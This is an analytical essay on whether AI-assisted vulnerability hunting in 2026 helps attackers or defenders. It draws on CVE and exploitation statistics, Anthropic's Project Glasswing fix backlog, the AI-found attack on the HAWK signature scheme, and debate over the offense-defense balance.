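AI tools have greatly increased the search for software flaws, so 2026 offers a partial test of the model. Publicly recorded flaws receive entries called CVEs. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the recent volume to AI-assisted searching. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) still cited a forecast of roughly 66,000, which had already been raised because of the surge.

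VulnCheck has evidence that attackers exploited 1,363 flaws in 2026, or about 1.4 percent of the total. That share fell from 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, or 1.3 percent.

If attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, that is weak evidence that defenders are winning. The number of recorded flaws depends on how hard people look and what they choose to report, and many of the new ones may be too minor for any attacker to bother with. If defenders record twice as many flaws and attackers exploit twice as many, the share stays the same while the number of exploited flaws doubles.

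The number of flaws that attackers began exploiting each month may have more than doubled during 2026. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months, about 83 a month. If the November total of 1,363 uses the same definition, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The share of recorded flaws that were exploited stayed near 1.4 percent because the number of recorded flaws grew about as fast.

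Other counts show a smaller rise or none. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's threat researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck's count misses most of the year's increase, which came after June.

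These figures also concern CVEs, which are public, while the model concerns flaws that only the attacker knows about. Attackers can exploit a CVE on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Greig quotes Google's researchers as attributing the rise in exploitation to fast attacks on particular high-risk flaws, not to a large number of new zero-days. They think attackers may be using language models to compare a program before and after a fix, which shows where the flaw was. So a defender's fix can help attackers find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

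For exploited flaws, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Cornelißen. Tenable (2026), summarising Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Half of the fixes therefore took longer than 43 days, while attackers had already exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days. Of the model's assumptions, these figures most directly contradict timely fixing.

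### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The backlog of fixes is easiest to see in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gives partner organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each project.

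Anthropic lists some of the open-source flaws in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November the ledger marked 217 as fixed and a further 4,866 as reported to maintainers. These figures come from a critical review, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also found that the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in two months, while total findings rose by almost 12,000.

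The ledger understates the fixes, though. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including some that the ledger doesn't list as patched. That is about 12 percent of the 5,087 reported. The dashboard showed 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even by this more generous count, maintainers patched about 208 flaws while Anthropic sent them roughly 2,800 new reports. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

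Part of the delay comes before the reports go out. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. Human checking is the bottleneck, so a faster model would only lengthen the queue unless it could also do the checking.

Maintainers then have to work out which reports matter. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor. According to Garrity, among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical in severity, while maintainers did so for only 51.3 percent. So the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. VulnCheck also found evidence of exploitation for only two of the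 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic.

Companies that search their own code seem to fix flaws much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers Anthropic's work on its own systems. A recent release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, had over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. The open-source ledger doesn't include fixes that partners make to their own products. These companies can assign paid staff to fix flaws, while a volunteer maintainer may receive dozens of reports and no extra help. The same AI tool can move a large company towards the part of the curve that favours defenders but leave a small project with a longer list of open flaws.

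The ledger also gives a rough idea of where software is on that curve. If two sides search independently, the share of one side's findings that the other side also has is an estimate of the share of all flaws that the other side has found. By November, VulnCheck had counted more than 1,600 duplicates among the ledger's 7,349 entries, or about 22 percent, and it suggests that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If that explains all the duplicates, other searchers had found about 22 percent of the flaws. This corresponds to an effort of about 0.25 in the ten-flaw model, well below the 0.69 at which attackers do best.

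On that estimate, more searching by everyone would still favour attackers. The true figure could be lower, since some duplicates may come from Anthropic's own repeated scans, and similar tools tend to find the same flaws. The estimate is also an average across about 680 very different projects, so a small, heavily studied program could be far past the peak while a neglected one has hardly been searched.

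### HAWK: a flaw found before anyone depended on the system

An attack can also help the defender if it comes early enough. HAWK was a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has changed it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the Mythos Preview model had found while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

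The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers measure in bits. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2<sup>128</sup> operations. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces the work to about 2<sup>64</sup>, which is less by a factor of 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed the scheme, so no users had to install a fix. If a scheme had already been in use, the same discovery would have started a race between attackers and everyone who needed to replace the scheme.

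Searching for weaknesses early therefore allows the fix to arrive in time, which often doesn't happen with ordinary software. It also takes little work compared with replacing a standard that millions of devices use. Developers can do the same with an AI model by attacking it before release, although retraining a model doesn't remove a weakness as completely as withdrawing a signature scheme does. HAWK is also a favourable example because the people who found the weakness published it. An attacker who found one in a scheme that was about to become a standard would have a reason to keep it secret until the scheme was in use.

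### Has new technology changed the balance before?

*Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises Maxwell Tabarrok's view that attackers and defenders have both become far more capable in computer security and biology over the past century. He argues that the balance between them has nevertheless not shifted much, and that attacks have not become more common relative to how much people use the technology. He thinks the same may be true of AI.

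It is reasonable to start by assuming that the balance stays roughly the same as both sides invest more, because most tools that help attackers find weaknesses also help defenders. But the historical evidence is hard to interpret. One graph used in the debate shows no clear long-run trend in deaths from conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Two countries may never fight if both know they could easily destroy each other. A steady rate of harm can also hide large changes on both sides, as when defenders respond to better attacks by spending much more.

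Another objection is that AI may remove a limit that has protected most people until now. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, calls this limit attacker scarcity. Few people can carry out a sophisticated attack, and they choose valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is therefore fairly safe from them, even if its defences are poor. If AI does the difficult parts of an attack cheaply, such companies become worth attacking.

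Attacks could become more common even if defence improves faster than attack. Suppose breaking into a small company takes $50,000 of expert work, succeeds half the time and earns the attacker $20,000 when it does. The average return is $10,000, so nobody tries. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $2,000, while better defences reduce the success rate to a quarter. The average return falls to $5,000, but the attack is now profitable, so the company goes from facing no attacks to facing many.

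Tabarrok and Irregular could therefore both be right, since Tabarrok describes the balance within each contest and Irregular describes how many contests there will be. Irregular also claims that AI helps attackers more because they can pick the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. The ten-flaw model shows that this doesn't guarantee a lasting advantage. Irregular's argument is stronger for organisations that can't afford to search and patch at all, because their effort stays low while attackers invest more.

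VulnCheck and Google count a flaw once in their totals, whether attackers use it against one large bank or 10,000 small companies, so the 2026 figures can't show whether attacker scarcity is ending. Testing this would require data on the number and size of the organisations attacked, and on how much skill the attackers had.
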